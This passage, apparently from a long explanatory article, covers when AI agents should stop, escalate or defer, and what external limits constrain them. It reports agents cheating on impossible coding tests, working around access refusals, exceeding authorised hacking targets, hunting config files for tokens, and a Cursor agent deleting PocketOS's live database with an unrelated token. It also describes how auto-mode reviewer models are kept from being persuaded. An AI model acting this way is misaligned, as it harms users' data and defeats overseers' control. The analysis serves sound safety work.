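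The original instructions had already told agents to stop, so the difference probably came from the harness. It had required a fixed number of turns, so an agent that correctly explained the fault still had to continue after its submission failed. However, giving agents a way to stop made them do slightly worse on solvable tasks.

Newer models still have this problem, though some have it less. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from ImpossibleBench.

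OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tasks in which the agent met a barrier, such as a refusal of access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 19%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a separate test on very difficult or impossible hacking challenges, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both tests without its production safeguards. It cautions that the hacking test covered only two planted targets, so a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary.

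Agents often continue even when they have enough evidence to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) took solvable repair tasks, added obstacles that only outside help could remove, and marked the step at which each agent had seen enough evidence that it needed help. Across eight frontier models, nearly every run that needed help reached that step, yet 34.0% still used up their whole budget. Giving agents a tool for handing the task over cut that share to 6.7%.

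An agent can stop without abandoning the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses problems from ImpossibleBench, recognises two honest responses to a faulty test: submitting a correct solution that fails it, or writing "ABORT" and reporting the fault. The migration agent could likewise load all the other customers, leave the test unchanged, and report that no single balance can satisfy it.

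## When should it hand a decision to a person or a stronger model?

When a test contradicts itself, the agent can't pass it, so it loses nothing by stopping to report the fault. Most decisions are less clear. The agent is probably right, and a person or a stronger model could check, but asking takes time and money.

Suppose the old billing system lists "Harbour Cafe" and "Harbour Café Ltd" at the same address. The migration agent thinks they are one customer, but if it merges them and is wrong, the firm will spend $20 separating their invoices. The agent could instead ask the owner, which would take $5 of the owner's time.

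### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, and assume for now that the owner always is. Acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of an error, while asking costs the same whatever the answer. The agent should therefore act only if

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} \le C_{\text{review}}, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge 1-\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

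Here the threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%.

| Chance that the agent is right | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $6 | $5 | Ask |
| 75% | $5 | $5 | Either |
| 80% | $4 | $5 | Act |

An agent that overestimates its chances by ten points treats a true 70% as 80%. It merges the records at an expected cost of $6 when a question would have cost $5. Its effective threshold drops from 75% to 65%, so its choices change only when the true probability is between those values. Over 100 decisions with true probabilities spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the total expected cost rises from $375 to $395. Ten points of underconfidence would also add $20, because the agent would ask unnecessary questions.

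Overconfidence does more damage when errors are expensive. If a wrong merge costs $200 and asking costs $5, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 97.5%. An agent that has a 90% chance of being right but believes it is certain will skip the question, saving $5 but accepting an expected cost of $20.

### From rejecting a case to deferring to a helper

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied programs that could decline to classify an example. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, and the program answers only if its most likely label has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program needs to know only whether the probability is above this threshold, not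 its exact value. With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time, so a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. For example, if a mistake about whether two records match would cost $20, the expected loss without a review is at most $10, and the agent should not pay $11 for one.

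Chow assumed the program's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The migration agent might match companies reliably by tax number but do badly with people who have common names. If only 75% of the past merges it rated at 90% were right for people, the firm should set the threshold for people at 90% and could leave the company threshold at 75%.

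Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejection, although the person who receives the case may get it wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", which accounts for the helper's errors. In its example, a model is poor at detecting unpigmented melanomas. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the helper's expected loss is the same on every example.

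The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) uses samples of an expert's decisions to learn both how to answer and when to defer. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a penalty for deferring that combines the expert's errors with a fixed amount for consulting the expert.

The same two costs change the agent's threshold. If the helper is right with probability *q*, asking costs the fee plus the helper's expected errors, so the agent should act if

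$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} \le C_{\text{help}}+(1-q)\,C_{\text{error}}, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge q-\frac{C_{\text{help}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

If the owner is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, and the agent should now act at 70%.

The formula also helps the agent choose among helpers. Suppose the agent is 70% sure, a stronger model costs $0.50 and is right 90% of the time, and the owner costs $5 and is always right:

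| Cost of an error | Act alone | Ask the stronger model | Ask the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $6 | $2.50 | $5 |
| $200 | $60 | $20.50 | $5 |

The stronger model is the better choice when a mistake would be minor, and the owner is the better choice when it would be serious. But *q* depends on the question. A stronger model may be good at matching names and still have no way to find out which of two balances the firm intends to collect.

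### The thresholds language models use

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured when eight language models hand over a decision. It used records of human choices: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. Each model predicted the outcome, saw its own prediction, and then either acted on it or escalated to a person.

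The researchers controlled how sure the model should be by adding a hint with a known accuracy, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below gives the ratio of error cost to review cost that would justify that threshold.

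| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold above 100% would usually escalate even if the hint were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The prompt didn't specify how to weigh mistakes against escalations, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a firm that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get far fewer escalations and more mistakes.

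To estimate the models' confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint. If a model then escalated as often as it had with a 90% accurate hint, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition (201 of 304). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

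The measure is indirect because nobody asked the models for a probability. Several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the hints became more accurate, so their choices probably depended on more than confidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move the models to a chosen threshold. They told the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%, and gave them more room to reason. The table shows how often the models made the choice that the rule recommends:

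| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it didn't help. Stating the costs alone hardly helped either. When Qwen was told the costs and could also reason, it could work out what they implied.

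Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers appeared to solve the problem. The answers showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

The trained model relied heavily on the hint, however. Without it, the model chose correctly about 84% of the time on the two datasets tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At extreme cost ratios, an invented figure often leads to the right choice anyway, but at a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, the score fell to between 48% and 68%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate *p*. A migration agent will rarely have a hint about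 how often merges like this one are right.

### Asking partway through a task

An agent can ask for help before it finishes a piece of work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the timing as an optimal-stopping problem. A small "junior" model tracks the probability that its answer will be right and can hand the task to a stronger "senior" model at any step.

The junior's belief *B* changes as evidence comes in. One kind of evidence is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Labelled past runs show how common each reading *e* is in runs that succeed and in runs that fail, and Bayes' rule turns this into an update of the odds:

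$$\frac{B_t}{1-B_t}=\frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}}\times\frac{P(e_t\mid\text{success})}{P(e_t\mid\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose the junior starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5. It then produces a reading that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones. This halves the odds to 0.75, so the estimated chance of success drops to 43%. A second such reading lowers it to 27%.

An agent whose belief falls below the break-even point may do better to take another step before asking, because the step may make the choice clearer. With the same $5 review and $20 error, an agent that is 60% sure it is right would face an expected cost of $8 if it acted now and $5 if it asked. Suppose one more step costs $0.10 and is equally likely to move its belief to 90% or 30%. At 90% the agent acts, at an expected cost of $2, and at 30% it asks, which costs $5. Waiting costs 0.10 + (2 + 5)/2 =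 $3.60 on average, which is less than asking now. The belief is still 60% on average after the extra step, but the agent can choose better between acting and asking.

Accounting for the value of waiting made a large difference in Shaikh's simulation. A rule that compared asking now with finishing the job alone escalated 68% of tasks, most of them at the first token, and 93.4% of final answers were correct. The optimal rule escalated 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of final answers were correct. Its escalation threshold was 2% to 8% for most of the run, then 75% at the last step, when waiting could provide no more information.

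Poor calibration limits the benefit of escalating. Shaikh proved that, at the break-even threshold, the average loss from a miscalibrated belief is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and the true belief. If an error costs $20 and the average gap is ten percentage points, the loss is at most $2 per decision. The worst failures are those in which the agent is confident. When 30% of the simulated failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior asked for help less often because those runs seemed to be going well.

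A small test with real models used 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter one as the senior. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior solved 80.9%. A policy that could hand a task to the senior mid-answer solved about 75%, and generated 30% fewer tokens than a policy that always let the junior finish first. The mid-answer policy used about as many tokens as the junior alone, though tokens from the larger model cost more.

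Shaikh published three predictions before the test, and two held. Handing over early beat waiting for a complete answer, and the belief separated successes from failures better as the answer grew. The third prediction, that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, has not been tested on real models. The test used one fixed threshold, so it doesn't show whether the calculated value of waiting helps in practice.

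A helper's average success rate can also overstate how often it succeeds on the tasks where help is needed. The senior solved 81% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the junior had failed, or 56%. If the junior is certain to fail and an error costs $20, asking the senior saves about $11 on average, not the $16 that the 81% rate would imply.

### Robots that ask for help

A model's stated probabilities can be useful even when they are badly calibrated, if somebody has checked them against known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle in a system called KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and one is metal.

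Before deployment, the researchers collect 400 practice situations and label the right action in each. They note the probability that the language model gave to that action. To succeed in 85% of new situations, they choose a cut-off that the right action clears in about 341 of the 400. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. The model lists four possible next actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
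2. It gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option at or above the cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

The remaining options will include the right one at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. With a worse model, more options remain, so the system asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of situations instead of 67%.

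A job with several steps needs a stricter cut-off, because the chance of failure grows with each step. KnowNo therefore calibrates on complete jobs, scoring each practice job by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. It sets the cut-off so that this step passes often enough.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's partly stated preferences. It completed 74% of the jobs, against a target of 75%, but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. When it never asked, it completed 38%. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and completed the task 76% of the time. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot could still fail to carry it out. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its actual success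 rate.

Unlike the break-even rule, KnowNo has the user set a success rate rather than the severity of an error, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a bottle in the wrong bin. Its guarantee is also an average over situations, so the permitted failures (15% of cases) could all occur in the most dangerous kind of task. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) takes cost into account by training a policy to spend as little as possible while meeting a reliability level that the user sets.

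Another method estimates reliability separately for each kind of case. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has three models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up past debates in which the models were similarly confident and calculates how often their answer was right. It then subtracts one margin for chance and another for differences between the cases. The system acts if the result clears a threshold, and a person reviews the question if no round does.

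The margin for chance is large. With the researchers' settings, it is about 8 points for 512 similar cases and 15 for 128, so 128 correct answers out of 128 would support a claim of only 85% accuracy. On the benchmarks where the system acted, it answered up to 84% of questions alone, and up to 96% of those answers were right. It made only 9% to 12% of the wrong decisions its budget allowed, partly because Wang and colleagues had tuned it to use no more than a tenth of that budget. On the hardest benchmarks, it passed most questions to people. The bound depends on assumptions about how similar the matched cases are, which the researchers could check only indirectly.

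### Reading a model's hidden states

A model may compute useful information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its words or token probabilities. In *Multi-Head Latent Control*, Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while generating each token. They trained two small networks, or heads, to read these numbers and left the model itself unchanged.

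The capability head estimates whether the model can handle the task. If the score is below 0.8, a larger model takes over. Otherwise, the resolution head checks whether the model should ask for more information, use a tool or abstain. If none of these scores exceeds 0.5, the system keeps the model's own answer. The researchers trained the capability head on 120,000 varied examples, with answers that another model had graded against references.

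They tested the system on AndroidWorld, a set of multi-step tasks on a phone, with the capability head choosing a model at each step:

| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Switching between them | Saving on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | 47% | 58% | 60% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 51% | 59% | 56% | 85.8% |

The savings exclude the small model's cost because it runs locally. On other benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, charts and general knowledge, switching cut the cost of the large model by 27% to 53% and kept most of its performance.

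Asking the small model to judge itself worked badly. Ghasemabadi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B not to answer when unsure. On a test of finding items on a computer screen, it declined only 4 of 1,581 questions, although it gets about half the test wrong. On a general-knowledge test, it declined 28 of 1,000 questions and gets about 290 wrong. The probabilities of its last 100 tokens also overlapped heavily between right and wrong answers. The capability head separated the two much better.

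The resolution head also made more accurate decisions than the models did on their own. On When2Call, which tests whether a model should answer, use a tool, ask a question or abstain, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 57.9% to 69.5%. It was trained on examples from the same benchmark, so it may be less accurate on other kinds of decisions.

These heads need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide, and each new model needs its own pair. The capability head estimates only *p*, not whether the larger model would do any better, so the system can call the larger model on tasks that both models will fail.

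### Uncertain costs and shared mistakes

Even with a good estimate of *p*, the agent needs the right costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assumed that costs were known and fixed, but the cost of an error often varies widely, and a rare disaster can account for most of the average. If nine wrong merges in ten cost $20 each and the tenth loses a customer worth $1,000, the expected cost of an error is $118. The threshold for a $5 question then rises from 75% to about 96%.

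The cost of asking also depends on how the agent asks. A question that halts the load until the owner wakes up could cost far more than $5. But the agent could set the doubtful pairs aside, load everyone else and send the owner one list in the morning. If the owner can check twenty pairs in $15 worth of time, each question costs $0.75, and the agent should ask about any merge it is less than 96% sure of.

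A long list is useful only if the owner reads it. If the owner approves every merge the agent proposes, *q* equals *p*, and asking takes time without preventing any errors. Ren and colleagues likewise assume that the person answers the robot's questions faithfully.

Treating linked decisions as separate can be the most expensive mistake. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the old system wrote dates with the month first, and the answer affects 500 invoices. If it applies the 75% threshold to each invoice, it will convert all 500 without asking. But all 500 depend on the same guess, so the agent is choosing between one $5 question and a 20% chance of a $10,000 mistake. At those stakes, it should be at least 99.95% sure before proceeding without asking.

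Past results are also a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the available information fits more than one answer, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. The two Harbour Cafe records are ambiguous, and a well-calibrated agent will have low confidence about them. An invoice in a currency the firm has never used is novel, and the agent could be confident about it without good reason. A separate filter can catch such cases without relying on the agent's confidence. For the migration, the harness could send every invoice in an unfamiliar currency to the owner before the agent decides anything.

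## Who sets the limits on what an agent may decide alone?

An escalation threshold relies on the agent to judge when it needs help, which is a poor safeguard against a mistake nobody can undo. Suppose deleting the wrong database would cost the firm $50,000, while asking the owner costs $5. The agent should then delete without asking only if it is at least 99.99% sure it has the right database. To be 95% confident that an agent is that reliable, the firm would need to see about 30,000 similar deletions without a mistake, a record no small firm will ever have.

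An agent can also be confidently wrong. If it is sure that the live database is a test copy, its doubt won't reach the threshold for asking. Some limits must therefore be set outside the agent and apply regardless of what it believes. The firm can set some of them, but others depend on the companies that make the model, build the harness and host the database.

### Five external limits

| Limit | In the migration | What it prevents | What it costs |
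|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can read the old database but not change it | Damage outside the job | Setup time, and delays when the job needs access nobody foresaw |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The owner confirms any deletion | Mistakes that the owner notices | Waiting, and the owner's attention |
| Spending cap | The harness stops the work at $200 | Endless loops and surprise bills | It may stop a job that is nearly done |
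| Plan review | The owner reads the stages before work starts | A misunderstood goal or a missing step | Reading time, and no protection against what the agent improvises later |
| Interrupt | The owner can halt a load while it runs | Further damage once somebody notices a problem | Somebody has to watch, and the work may stop halfway |

A database permission works even when the agent is certain and nobody is watching, because the database rejects the command. Approval depends on a person, who may be slow to answer. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price. An approval can also go out of date. If the owner agrees on Thursday morning to switch the invoicing program over, and staff then enter 31 more invoices in the old system, the switch the owner approved is no longer safe.

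The harness has to check a spending cap before each purchase. If an agent has spent $190 and its next model call could cost $15, enough to exceed the cap, the harness should refuse the call. The cap doesn't prevent other kinds of damage, since a command that deletes a database costs almost nothing to run.

An interrupt has to stop the harness, including any subagents and queued commands, because a message to the model only adds text to its prompt. Even then, the interrupt may come too late. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,000 files.

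### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's environment for testing changes, and it went wrong in four steps:

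1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway's system carried out the command at once.

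The deletion took nine seconds. When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

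The agent should have escalated at the second step. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and asking about the mismatch would have taken a few minutes. It also had no authority to use the token, because nobody had given it that token for the task.

A confidence threshold might not have prompted either question. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event isn't a reliable record of how it chose, but this one fits the circumstances, because the volume had the same name in staging and production (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*).

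The deletion was possible because the token had access to the whole account. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that the setup process didn't make this choice obvious. These options mostly restrict where a token works. Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do, so that a token for managing domains could never delete storage.

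Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes this as an apparent admission of some responsibility. The delay is probably the most useful of the changes, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. It requires little more than two days of extra storage.

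Most of the other limits would not have helped PocketOS. The deletion cost nothing, so a spending cap would not have blocked it. A reviewer would not have seen the deletion in the plan for a routine staging task, because the agent improvised it. An interrupt could not have stopped a single command, even though Crane told Aquino that the deletion happened on a screen Crane was watching. A confirmation step could have worked, but only if the agent couldn't confirm the deletion itself. Crane therefore wants confirmation by a separate route, such as a text message or email.

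Other agents have also looked for another way in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Another company also lost data this way after PocketOS did. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. The backups saved only part of the data.

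### What developers tell their models

The PocketOS agent worked under written rules. In its explanation, it quoted one prohibiting destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't quite cover the deletion, although its purpose plainly did.

Model developers also publish rules meant to apply across many tasks. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent should work within an agreed scope of autonomy. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit harm from mistakes. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent can therefore guess a date format and continue, but it should be much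 more careful about a guess that leads to a deletion.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code that will guide its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Of the three documents, this one gives the plainest instruction for a case like PocketOS, where the agent should have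 reported that it couldn't finish.

Such documents can influence what an agent tends to do, but they can't make a forbidden action impossible. An agent may also fail to recognise that a rule applies, for example if it wrongly believes it is deleting test data. Crane draws the same conclusion about prompts and argues that the systems that receive an agent's commands should enforce the limits.

### How much do people let agents decide?

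Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at how people supervise agents in ordinary use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the time Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

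Anthropic attributes the figures to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

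Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reasons for each kind of stop were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical background it lacked | 32% |
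| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The fourth reason on Claude's side applied at PocketOS. Asking for access is evidently normal for this agent, but it can't be relied on to ask every time.

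Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 0.8%, a 400-step migration would contain about three irreversible actions. An owner who approved only those would review about three actions instead of 400, provided the harness could identify them.

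These figures are rough. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it couldn't see checks that customers made later. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and covers only Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, so there may be less supervision on the tasks that need it more.

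Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It classified decisions as planning (what to do and what counts as done) or execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. This division of labour is sensible when execution means choosing which file to edit, but deleting the volume at PocketOS was also an execution decision.

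### Is frequent approval a safeguard or a habit?

Requiring a person to approve every action seems like the safest policy because the person can stop the agent before it does damage and may know things the agent doesn't, such as which database is live. Someone who read each command carefully would have had a good chance of stopping the PocketOS deletion.

Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, object that frequent permission prompts create their own safety problem because users stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the actions were bad.

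Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline supports the claim about fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because the testers missed about five commands in six even early on. They may have cared less because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. An owner protecting ten years of billing records would probably do better, though fatigue might erase that advantage by the two-hundredth prompt.

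Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review actions instead of a person. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. The rest go through a quick filter that is biased towards blocking, and only those it flags get a slower review. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

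In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

Auto mode did somewhat worse on an earlier, harder test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of agents going beyond what the user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a rate of between one and two per 400-step job.

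Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Both companies have a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user. But without auto mode, commands often run with no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and many users have written rules that allow almost any command.

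In the February study, Anthropic argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action, saying such laws would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. The evidence supports dropping approval for routine commands but not for rare, serious decisions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the migration, the owner should get a few questions that state the consequences, such as "Delete the old database, which holds 12,000 invoices?", and no questions about date formats.

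### Editing the plan

People seem to examine plans more closely than commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference may be a matter of taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it shows what the commands are for.

Editing a plan lets people correct it more precisely than rejecting it does. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays a plan as a dependency graph. People can add, remove, merge or split steps directly in the graph, or describe a change in words and let a model rewrite the plan. A written comment can apply to the whole plan or only to selected steps.

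When a user selects some steps of a plan to comment on, the model receives only those steps and the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest. This protects the parts the user was happy with, but the model may miss a change that is needed elsewhere. Suppose the user selects "load the records" and writes "include closed accounts". The model rewrites the loading step, but the export step before it still leaves those accounts out. The user would do better to comment on the whole plan, then check that nothing unrelated has changed.

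He and colleagues tested the tool with 13 people at a research lab, who used the two ways of editing together. All 13 used language models at least daily, so a business owner who uses them less often might find the graph harder to work with.

An approved plan can also help limit what the agent does later. If the harness compares each risky action with the plan, it can pause an agent that tries to delete something no step mentions. The owner then gets a question about only that action, which nobody had reviewed.

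## Can control be learned or computed instead of prompted?

An agent has to make hundreds of decisions within the limits people set. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) states that most orchestrators still rely on hand-written prompts and rules. A developer can instead train the controller on the results of many runs, or calculate its decisions in advance from probabilities and costs.

### One reward for hundreds of decisions

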